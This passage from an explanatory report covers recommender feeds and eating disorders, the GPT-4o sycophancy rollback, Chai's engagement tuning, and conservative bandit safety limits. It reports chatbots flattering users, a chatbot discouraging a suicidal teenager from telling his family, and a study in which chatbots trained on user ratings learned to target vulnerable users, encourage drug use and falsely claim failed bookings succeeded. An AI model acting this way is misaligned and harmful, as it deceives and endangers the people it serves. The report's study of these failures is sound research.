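Checking many subgroups separately can produce false alarms. If a company tests 20 unrelated groups at the 0.05 threshold and the change affects none of them, it still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It has to choose in advance which groups to check, or confirm an alarming result in a second test, which exposes more people to the possible harm.

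### What TikTok shows people with eating disorders

Eating disorders are the best-studied case of a feed that treats a vulnerable group differently. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. They looked at four types of video, the worst of which they call "toxic" because it resembles material that promotes anorexia. The abstract, as quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, gives these differences:

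| Type of video | Extra videos for users with eating disorders | Ratio to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder | +4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is so large partly because healthy users see almost no such videos. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a follow-up by Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), gives absolute numbers for a patient group of the same size and make-up. On average, each patient received 5,871 videos in a month, of which 39 promoted eating disorders. If the ratio of 44 applied to those 39 videos, a healthy user would have received about one. The comparison is rough because the follow-up used a broader method to detect such videos.

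Even within this group, the average hides large differences between patients. Half received 13 or fewer videos promoting eating disorders (the median was 13.5), while the most exposed patient received 157.

In the 2024 study, users with eating disorders were also somewhat more likely to press "like" on these videos, but that difference was small compared with the difference in how many they received. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a later review, argues that TikTok was probably responding to passive signals such as watch time. This fits the newer audits in which watch time influenced the feed most. However, users can also show interest by searching, which may explain some of the extra videos. The same review describes a study of 78 young patients in which those who felt worse about themselves because of TikTok were more likely to have searched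 for and browsed content about dieting and recovery.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent on TikTok, but the people with eating disorders found it much harder to stop. A company that tracked only total use would have missed the problem. *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk*, a survey by the American eating disorder charity NEDA, found a similar pattern. Respondents who said social media had triggered their symptoms spent about as much time online as those who said it hadn't, but they encountered more talk of weight loss and found body-focused content harder to avoid. This evidence is weaker than the viewing data because the respondents weren't a random sample and were judging the cause of their own symptoms.

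It is less clear whether the videos made anyone more ill. The 2024 study found that people whose feeds were more skewed towards these videos had more severe symptoms. The follow-up found no such link among patients, either for the number of videos promoting eating disorders or for their share of the feed. But with 42 people, it could easily have missed a modest effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41, a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.30, and a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.10.

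Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of cause. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of TikTok, eating disorders and body image. They include experiments in which people felt less satisfied with their bodies after watching fitness or thin-ideal videos than after watching control videos. Most participants in this research were young white women, often students, without a diagnosed disorder. The experiments establish that some videos can do short-term harm, but they do not show how 39 videos a month affect a patient with anorexia.

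### Meta's study of teenagers

Meta has looked for a similar pattern on Instagram. A U.S. House of Representatives document (2021) reproduces an account of internal research from March 2020, in which Instagram's staff warned that the Explore page, where an algorithm picks the photos and videos, could send users deep into harmful content. In October 2025, Reuters described a newer internal study in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. According to the story, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then sampled by hand what those teenagers had seen over three months.

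For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, 10.5% of what they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that judged body types or dwelt on disordered eating. For the others, the share was 3.3%. A wider range of sensitive content, including risky behaviour and cruelty, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% for the others. If Meta had only averaged over all 1,149 teenagers, it would have found that about 4.7% of content was adjacent to eating disorders, less than half the share that the first group saw.

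The researchers wrote that it was "not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings", since unhappy teenagers might have been looking for such posts. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, considered its method robust and thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them harmful content. The findings support that idea and the researchers' alternative equally well.

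Meta grouped teenagers by how they said they felt after using Instagram, not by how they had felt about their bodies before they joined. The 223 may therefore include teenagers who became vulnerable because their feeds happened to fill with such posts, as well as those who were vulnerable already.

Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because Meta designed them to detect rule violations and this content didn't break its rules. A Meta spokesperson said the study showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that it had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025.

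### Acting on a weakness nobody disclosed

Neither platform needs to be told that a user has an eating disorder. Suppose a woman who has told no one about hers comes across a video of what a slim stranger eats in a day and watches it twice. The recommender records a long watch time. Other users who lingered on such videos also tended to linger on calorie-counting videos, so the model predicts that she will too and shows her one. If she watches it to the end, the model raises its estimate of how likely she is to linger on others like it. The system stores numbers that place her near people who watch similar things, many of whom happen to be ill, but it never stores anything like a diagnosis.

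Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people in Britain who had experienced disordered eating for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*. Participants described watching one video and then getting more and more like it. They also described a strong impulse to watch these videos even when they knew it was bad for them, which would register as interest in a system trained on watch time. One had tried telling TikTok that she was not interested and felt that it worked against her.

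People trying to get better can send the same signal. In the 2026 follow-up, patients who received more recovery videos also received far more videos promoting eating disorders (correlation 0.91). The correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers controlled for the total number of videos each person received. They suggest that both kinds of video appeal to the same people, so a model trained to predict engagement links them. They also describe an earlier study by Golbeck, which found that Pinterest recommended harmful posts after a user had viewed recovery posts.

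Creators' own labels make the two kinds harder to separate. Griffiths and colleagues examined 250 posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained something that could reinforce a disorder, such as weight comparisons or calorie counts.

A recommender can only choose among existing videos, but a chatbot can adapt its words to each user. Chatbots trained on simulated user feedback did this when they learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible.

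### Trials or the use of what trials taught

Neither study isolates the effect of exploration, so these findings shouldn't be treated as evidence against it. The studies recorded which videos or posts people received, but not why the system picked them. A dieting video might have been a trial of an uncertain option, a confident prediction based on earlier viewing, or a response to a search. The studies also didn't vary the platform's goal.

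If TikTok had picked its trials at random, people with eating disorders and healthy users would have received about the same number of toxic videos from them. A ratio of 44 has to come mostly from something that differs between the groups, such as what the system had learned about each user or what the users looked for. This suggests exploitation in the technical sense and, if watch time was the signal, a poor goal as well. Exploration could still explain some of the gap, though, because it isn't always random. A UCB algorithm, for example, might send extra trials to people whose early viewing suggested an interest.

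Exploration might also have helped some of these users by uncovering interests other than dieting. To find out which effect is larger, a platform would have to randomly assign users different amounts of exploration, then measure how often a first dieting video leads to many more and how often a video on another topic ends a run of dieting videos. It would also need enough people with eating disorders in each group, which again raises the problem of identifying them.

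### Who counts as vulnerable

Laws usually define vulnerable people by listing traits. Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues examine several of these definitions in *Vulnerable by Design*. The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act refer to characteristics such as age, disability, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and Britain's Online Safety Act singles out children and vulnerable adults, among others. None of the definitions explicitly covers people with eating disorders, although a severe case might count as a disability. For the two EU laws, Nyhan and colleagues cite the European Commission's original proposals, and the final texts may define vulnerability differently.

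They argue that such lists misplace the problem. Following the legal theorist Martha Fineman, they treat vulnerability as part of being human and say that a recommender's design can make anyone vulnerable. Dieting videos may not harm most people, but a platform that recommends too many of them may harm someone with an eating disorder. The way the Meta study formed its groups fits this view.

The argument that anyone can be vulnerable is a good reason not to stop at a list, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding whom to check on. Defining vulnerability relative to a particular output is more practical. A person recovering from anorexia is vulnerable to calorie counts but may be no more at risk from gambling videos than anybody else. Vulnerability also changes with time, since someone can be well in March and relapse or lose a parent by May. A legal category such as age is easy to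 check, but it includes many people who are in no danger and misses many who are.

### The privacy cost of protecting people

A company has to know more about its users to apply a more precise definition of vulnerability. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that recovery hashtags probably signal vulnerability, and they want platforms to be especially careful with the content alongside those hashtags. To do that for an individual, a platform would have to treat an interest in recovery videos as a possible sign of illness. The user has not agreed to this guess about their health, and it may be wrong.

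The same guess could help a company exploit the illness. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had or once had eating disorders. Some said advertisements for dieting and fitness "bombarded" them after they engaged with material about eating disorders. The interviews can't establish how the advertisers reached them, but a list of people who probably have eating disorders would be valuable to companies that sell diets.

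Vulnerable users have already lost some privacy, because the feed treats them differently. A platform that refuses to look for them on privacy grounds, while its recommender responds to their symptoms, protects itself from knowing about the harm more than it protects them. But an explicit label adds risks. Staff can search for it, a court can demand it and a thief can publish it, none of which is easy with unlabelled numbers inside a model.

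Labels would also be wrong for many people. In the earlier example, a change helps 98% of users and harms 2%. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is much better than the TikTok classifier for compulsive use did. Among 10,000 people, it flags 180 correctly and 490 wrongly, so nearly three quarters of those flagged are not vulnerable. If the company withholds the change from everyone flagged, the average gain still rises from 0.58 to 0.89, and the number of people harmed falls from 200 to 20. An inaccurate filter can therefore be worth having when wrongly flagged people miss only a small improvement. It is much harder to justify if the company keeps the flags or uses them for anything else.

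Blocking content for flagged users can also remove posts that help them. In the follow-up study, patients received about 139 recovery videos a month, or between three and four for each video that promoted a disorder. A crude filter would remove both kinds. Many of the adults in the Loughborough interviews used recovery advice and body-positive posts to cope, and some had developed their own routines of blocking and unfollowing. But half of the recovery posts that Griffiths and colleagues examined had harmful features, so patients would lose fewer than 139 helpful videos a month.

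A platform could protect people without classifying them by limiting how much of anyone's feed a risky subject may fill. If Instagram had capped content adjacent to eating disorders at 5% for every teenager, the average for the 223 would have fallen by at least half, while a teenager at the other group's average of 3.3% would have been unaffected. The platform would have to recognize the content reliably, and Meta had only recently begun to build a tool for that, but misclassifying a post is less intrusive than misjudging a person's health.

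A company can also look for harm without guessing which users are ill, by testing groups defined by facts it already holds, such as age. Paula Saukko, who led the Loughborough study, cites British health survey data indicating that about one in five girls aged 17 to 19 in England has an eating disorder. If each girl with an eating disorder lost 20 units from the imaginary change and the others gained 1, a test on girls that age would show an average loss of 3.2 units instead of a gain of 0.58.

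Researchers can study the harm in detail by asking volunteers for their data. The participants in the TikTok studies downloaded their own data, reported their diagnoses and agreed to let researchers combine the two. Kruger and colleagues recommend more of this work but warn that such detailed records raise ethical problems even when researchers hold them. With a sample of volunteers, researchers can find out whether a feed is harming people with anorexia without the platform labelling its other users, although the volunteers may not be typical.

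An assistant may not need to infer sensitive facts, because users often state them themselves. Someone who mentions their anorexia while asking for help with a meal plan does so to get a better answer. If the company stores that fact to protect them later, it can also use the fact for every other purpose its memory system serves, including choosing which users get the next experimental version.

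## What happened when chatbots were tuned to user approval

The best-documented case of an experimental chatbot version going wrong is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. The company withdrew it within days because it praised and encouraged users almost regardless of what they said. Researchers call this sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

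Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. One is OpenAI's own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The other is a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How the update reached everyone

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the training process scores them on several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, engineers tried several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial on its own, so OpenAI combined them.

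One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that this was apparently new, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

Adding a training signal can change a model's behaviour even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

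OpenAI's engineers made many slightly different versions of the update, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small share of users. According to four employees, a version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers felt the model was "slightly off". Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

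OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and its evaluations looked good. Users liked the new version, and the company launched it despite the subjective misgivings of a few experts.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained. When one asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to discourage flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

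That version, called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that it was sycophantic too. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company therefore had no baseline policy that it both trusted and was willing to return to.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its post gives no results from training the same model with and without the ratings, so its explanation of their role is an informed diagnosis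 rather than an experimental finding.

### How far the test resembled a bandit

OpenAI's procedure resembled explore-first, an algorithm that tries every option and then keeps the winner. Here the options were the versions, and the reward was user preference and daily return. An explore-first algorithm would also have released HH. The test worked as exploration because it found the version that scored highest, but the score measured the wrong things.

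The comparison with a bandit is imperfect. A bandit chooses from a list that its designers supply, but OpenAI trained its candidates partly on user approval and then compared them on user approval, so flattery could be rewarded in both training and testing. This made the A/B test a poor check on the training. OpenAI also chose one version for everyone, whereas a contextual bandit could have given different versions to different users. The test's averages could also have hidden harm to a few users.

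People also made the final choice, and they could have decided against the numbers. An explore-first algorithm stops learning once it has picked a winner, but OpenAI kept monitoring HH and reversed its decision within days, after the general release led users to complain publicly.

### Chai's experiment with engagement

Two years earlier, Chai Research had tuned its chatbots to keep users talking. Its app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the tuning in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a small model on millions of past exchanges to predict whether a reply would keep the conversation going or lead the user to press "retry" for a different one. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies for each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted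 score.

To see whether this brought people back, they split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to the same chatbot without the scoring model.

| What the model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press "retry" | +3.6% | +24.7% |
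| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The best way to lengthen conversations was therefore not the best way to bring people back. With more training data and other refinements, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

Explicit approval was a weak signal on Chai. Of the replies that users rated, 84% received the maximum four stars, and a model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

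Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves. They report no measure of whether users were better off, which was also missing from the tests of watch time on video platforms. The experiment does show that a company can train a chatbot to be more engaging using ordinary usage logs and a fairly simple method.

### An early warning from simulated users

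*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied what a model might learn if a company trained it directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The chatbot talked with users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on the good and bad ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

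They set up four situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating:

- In therapy-style chats, a user wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure.
- In advice chats, a user was wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In political chats, a user held strong opinions.

After only a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful actions, and agree with extreme political views. The method explored only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. Williams and colleagues expected better exploration to make the manipulation more effective, just as it would make a system better at pursuing any other poor goal.

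In a more realistic version of the therapy chats, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose that 2 users in 100 rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while the other 98 do the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice produces a total rating of 98 − 2 = 96, and giving everyone encouragement produces −96. Encouraging only those two users and giving the rest sound advice produces 100. The gain over giving everyone sound advice is small, but training a system to maximize its ratings still favors it.

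In the main version, each user's background hinted at their character, such as whether they were gullible or independent. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting still appeared when they removed the hint of gullibility, so the model could use other cues.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed in standard safety training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm in therapy chats, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies in the booking chats, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

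The simulation doesn't measure how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers set that in advance. They acknowledge this and argue that a small minority is enough. Later studies have separately tested two of the assumptions, that people reward flattery and that models change their answers to suit the person. None repeats the whole cycle of retraining a chatbot on ratings from real people in distress.

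### Whether people reward flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Afterward, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

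This directly shows that user approval can be misleading. A company comparing these two chatbots on users' ratings and expected return would have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile.

Sycophancy was also common in models already on the market. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. In response to ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. This result also appears in the version published in *Science* in 2026.

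People differ in whether they want flattery from a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

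Existing collections of human ratings show an even weaker preference for agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets in which people had compared chatbot replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

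The difference also seems to depend on who rates the replies and what instructions they are given. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings do not simply teach models to flatter. Their audit did not include ChatGPT's thumbs data, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's diagnosis, but it suggests looking for other sources of sycophancy too. One is the AI judge that many companies use to score replies in training. When the researchers asked a language model to write scoring rules for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, the rules rewarded replies that "validate their views".

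The researchers trained a small model under rules that emphasized 20 such values and under rules that emphasized the opposite. After 10 steps of training, the rate of unwarranted agreement differed by 0.34 points, and after 1,000 steps by 2.95 points. They had picked values likely to produce the effect, so its size is weak evidence about commercial models. But the growing difference shows how training can amplify a slight bias in a reward signal.

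### What memory adds

Later research supports OpenAI's remark that memory makes sycophancy worse "in some cases". In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for everyday questions for two weeks. They then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without context from the students' chats. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from past chats, increased sycophantic agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

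Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test, giving 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than without personalization.

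A model can also "remember" things the user never told it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for excessive personalization, includes questions that check for these false memories.

As with the midnight gambling clips, the harm in these tests came from how the system used information it already had. The system was not exploring in any of them, and the harm appeared without further training. The wide differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce it.

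It is less clear that memory makes people more attached to an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The study randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had no personal information.

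Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, but by about the same amount in every group. Personalization didn't make them accept more impossible suggestions either. In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details people shared grew faster from day to day with the chatbot that had memory. If that result holds up, giving a chatbot memory would lead people to tell it more that it could store. However, the study lasted only five days, and its chatbots weren't tuned to win approval.

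### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

HH won its A/B test partly because people came back to it daily. A month earlier, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published evidence that heavy use can be a bad sign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

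People who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less with other people at the end of the study, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. Voice chatbots seemed to do slightly better than text chatbots at average levels of use, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

The study can't show that long use caused these outcomes, because Fang and colleagues randomized the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may become lonelier and chat more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes over the month could reflect the season. Use was also light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28.

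In a companion paper on ordinary users, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral way, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Counting daily returns can't distinguish those people from someone who checks recipes every evening. The same problem arose in the data from TikTok users who reported compulsion.

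Later research supports the worry about human contact, though the effects are modest. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. The chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, so sycophancy can have this effect without memory. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed the same users of the companion app Character.AI twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. As in the MIT study, users chose how much to use the chatbots.

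### From a reward signal to a crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one case, Adam Raine, a California teenager, discussed suicide with the chatbot, which sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI.

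The conversations in such cases are strong evidence that ChatGPT gave dangerous replies to vulnerable users, but much weaker evidence about which reward signal produced those replies or what would have happened without them. The dates don't support blaming the April update, HH, which was the default for less than a week at the end of that month. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and Altman was receiving strange emails from people enthralled by the chatbot that same month.

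OpenAI says that update added the thumbs-up signal. If so, the flattery in GG, and in whatever version those people were using in March, must have had at least one other source. It may have come from paid annotators' ratings or the rules given to AI judges, but the published accounts do not give enough information to tell.

Counts of troubled users also do not show whether chatbots caused their problems. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and perhaps some whom the chatbot helped.

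A randomized comparison would provide better evidence, and OpenAI ran one as an A/B test. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it did not measure the most important outcome.

### What the companies changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped HH. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some versions first. Volunteers would know they were in a test, which the people who first received HH may not have known.

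GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That must often be true, but daily user numbers would also have counted in HH's favour.

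Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. About 6% asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of the ones about relationships and 38% of the ones about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

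Claude gave way 18% of the time when users pushed back against its answers and 9% of the time when they didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic created artificial training conversations based on the typical forms of pushback. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles, so the reward did not depend on whether a user was pleased.

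Anthropic then used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differently from OpenAI. Rating a response also shares the conversation with Anthropic, which searched these conversations for cases where older models had been sycophantic. It had newer models continue them from the middle, which is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently just written. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Because much else had changed between the two models, Anthropic could not determine how much of the improvement came from the new training. The study also used another Claude model to grade the responses.

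## Whether the safety limits used in bandits work for conversation

OpenAI learned how bad its flattering update was only after releasing it to everyone. For about a decade, bandit researchers have designed algorithms that limit the damage they do while learning. Most of these limits rely on an acceptable default and a numerical measure of how badly each trial went, available soon afterward. An assistant often has neither, though a toothbrushing app comes close to having both.

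### A budget for losses

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Its baseline policy is the existing site. If μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round and α is the share the company can afford to lose, then after every round t the algorithm must satisfy

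total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

Each baseline round earns μ₀, but the rule requires only (1 − α)μ₀, so the round adds αμ₀ to a budget for trials. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. Each baseline round then adds 0.05 to the budget, while a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.45. Nine baseline rounds offset one such trial, and 90 offset ten. After those 100 rounds, the total is 90 × 0.5 = 45, exactly 90% of the 50 that the baseline would have earned.

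The algorithm finds the option that UCB would choose and calculates what the budget would be if that option were as bad as the data allow. If the budget would stay at zero or above, it tries the option. Otherwise, it uses the baseline. An untried option might earn nothing, so in this example the first trial comes in round 10. Wu and colleagues prove that this caution only adds to the regret, whereas saving the whole budget before exploring multiplies it.

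The basic version assumes that the company knows the baseline's average reward and that every option's average lies between 0 and 1. An assistant that has run for months roughly meets the first assumption, at least if the reward is its rate of thumbs-ups. The second is a problem because, on a scale from 0 to 1, a reply that talks someone out of calling a doctor reduces the budget by 0.45, the same as a reply the user ignored, and nine ordinary conversations are enough to restore that amount.

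A wider scale doesn't solve this. If the company scores the disastrous conversation at −1,000, it takes about 20,000 ordinary conversations to offset it, but a service with a million conversations a day has that many in half an hour. Any limit on a sum allows a disaster once enough good results have accumulated, and the person who suffers it may not be one of those who had the good results. A separate budget for each user would at least stop some users' good results from offsetting harm to others, but it would still eventually allow a disaster for anyone who used the service long enough.

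*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards users actually produce instead of expected rewards. This guards the company against bad luck, but the limit still applies to the total. The rule in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter, because each round's expected reward must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. In the example, the algorithm can't choose an option with an expected reward below 0.45, however well it did in earlier rounds. This is close to the strict rule for fiduciary bandits, but allows a 10% shortfall.

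A limit on every round suits an assistant much better, but it applies to expected reward, which is also an average. A reply style that earns 0.5 from 98% of users and 0 from the other 2% has an expected reward of 0.49, so it passes the limit unless the algorithm can tell the two groups apart.

### Limiting what actually happens

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, a paper from August 2026, limit the outcome itself. They have in mind a drug whose dose affects both its benefit and its side effects. Earlier methods keep the expected cost of each dose below a threshold τ. Dragazis and Pacchiano require the cost that actually occurs to stay below τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A dose meets this requirement if

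g × (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where g is the strength of the dose's effect, from 0 to 1, c is the patient's expected cost at full strength, and κ measures how widely costs vary.

Suppose c and τ are both 0.5, κ is 0.2 and δ is 1%. A limit on expected cost allows the full dose, but half of these patients would then exceed the threshold if costs fall evenly on either side of their average. The new rule adds a safety margin of 0.61 to the expected cost, so it limits patients to about 45% of the full dose.

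The algorithm has to learn c from experience. It starts with a low dose, then assumes the highest cost and the greatest benefit consistent with the data. In the experiments, costs exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano used synthetic data and records of battery charging, in which current was the dose and temperature was the cost. They have not tried the method on patients.

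The method needs a single adjustable quantity whose effect is known in advance and which is always safe when set to zero. The number of follow-up questions in a chat might serve, but nobody has measured how the effects of bluntness vary with its degree. Zero is not always safe in conversation either, since an assistant that says nothing to someone asking about an overdose may do harm.

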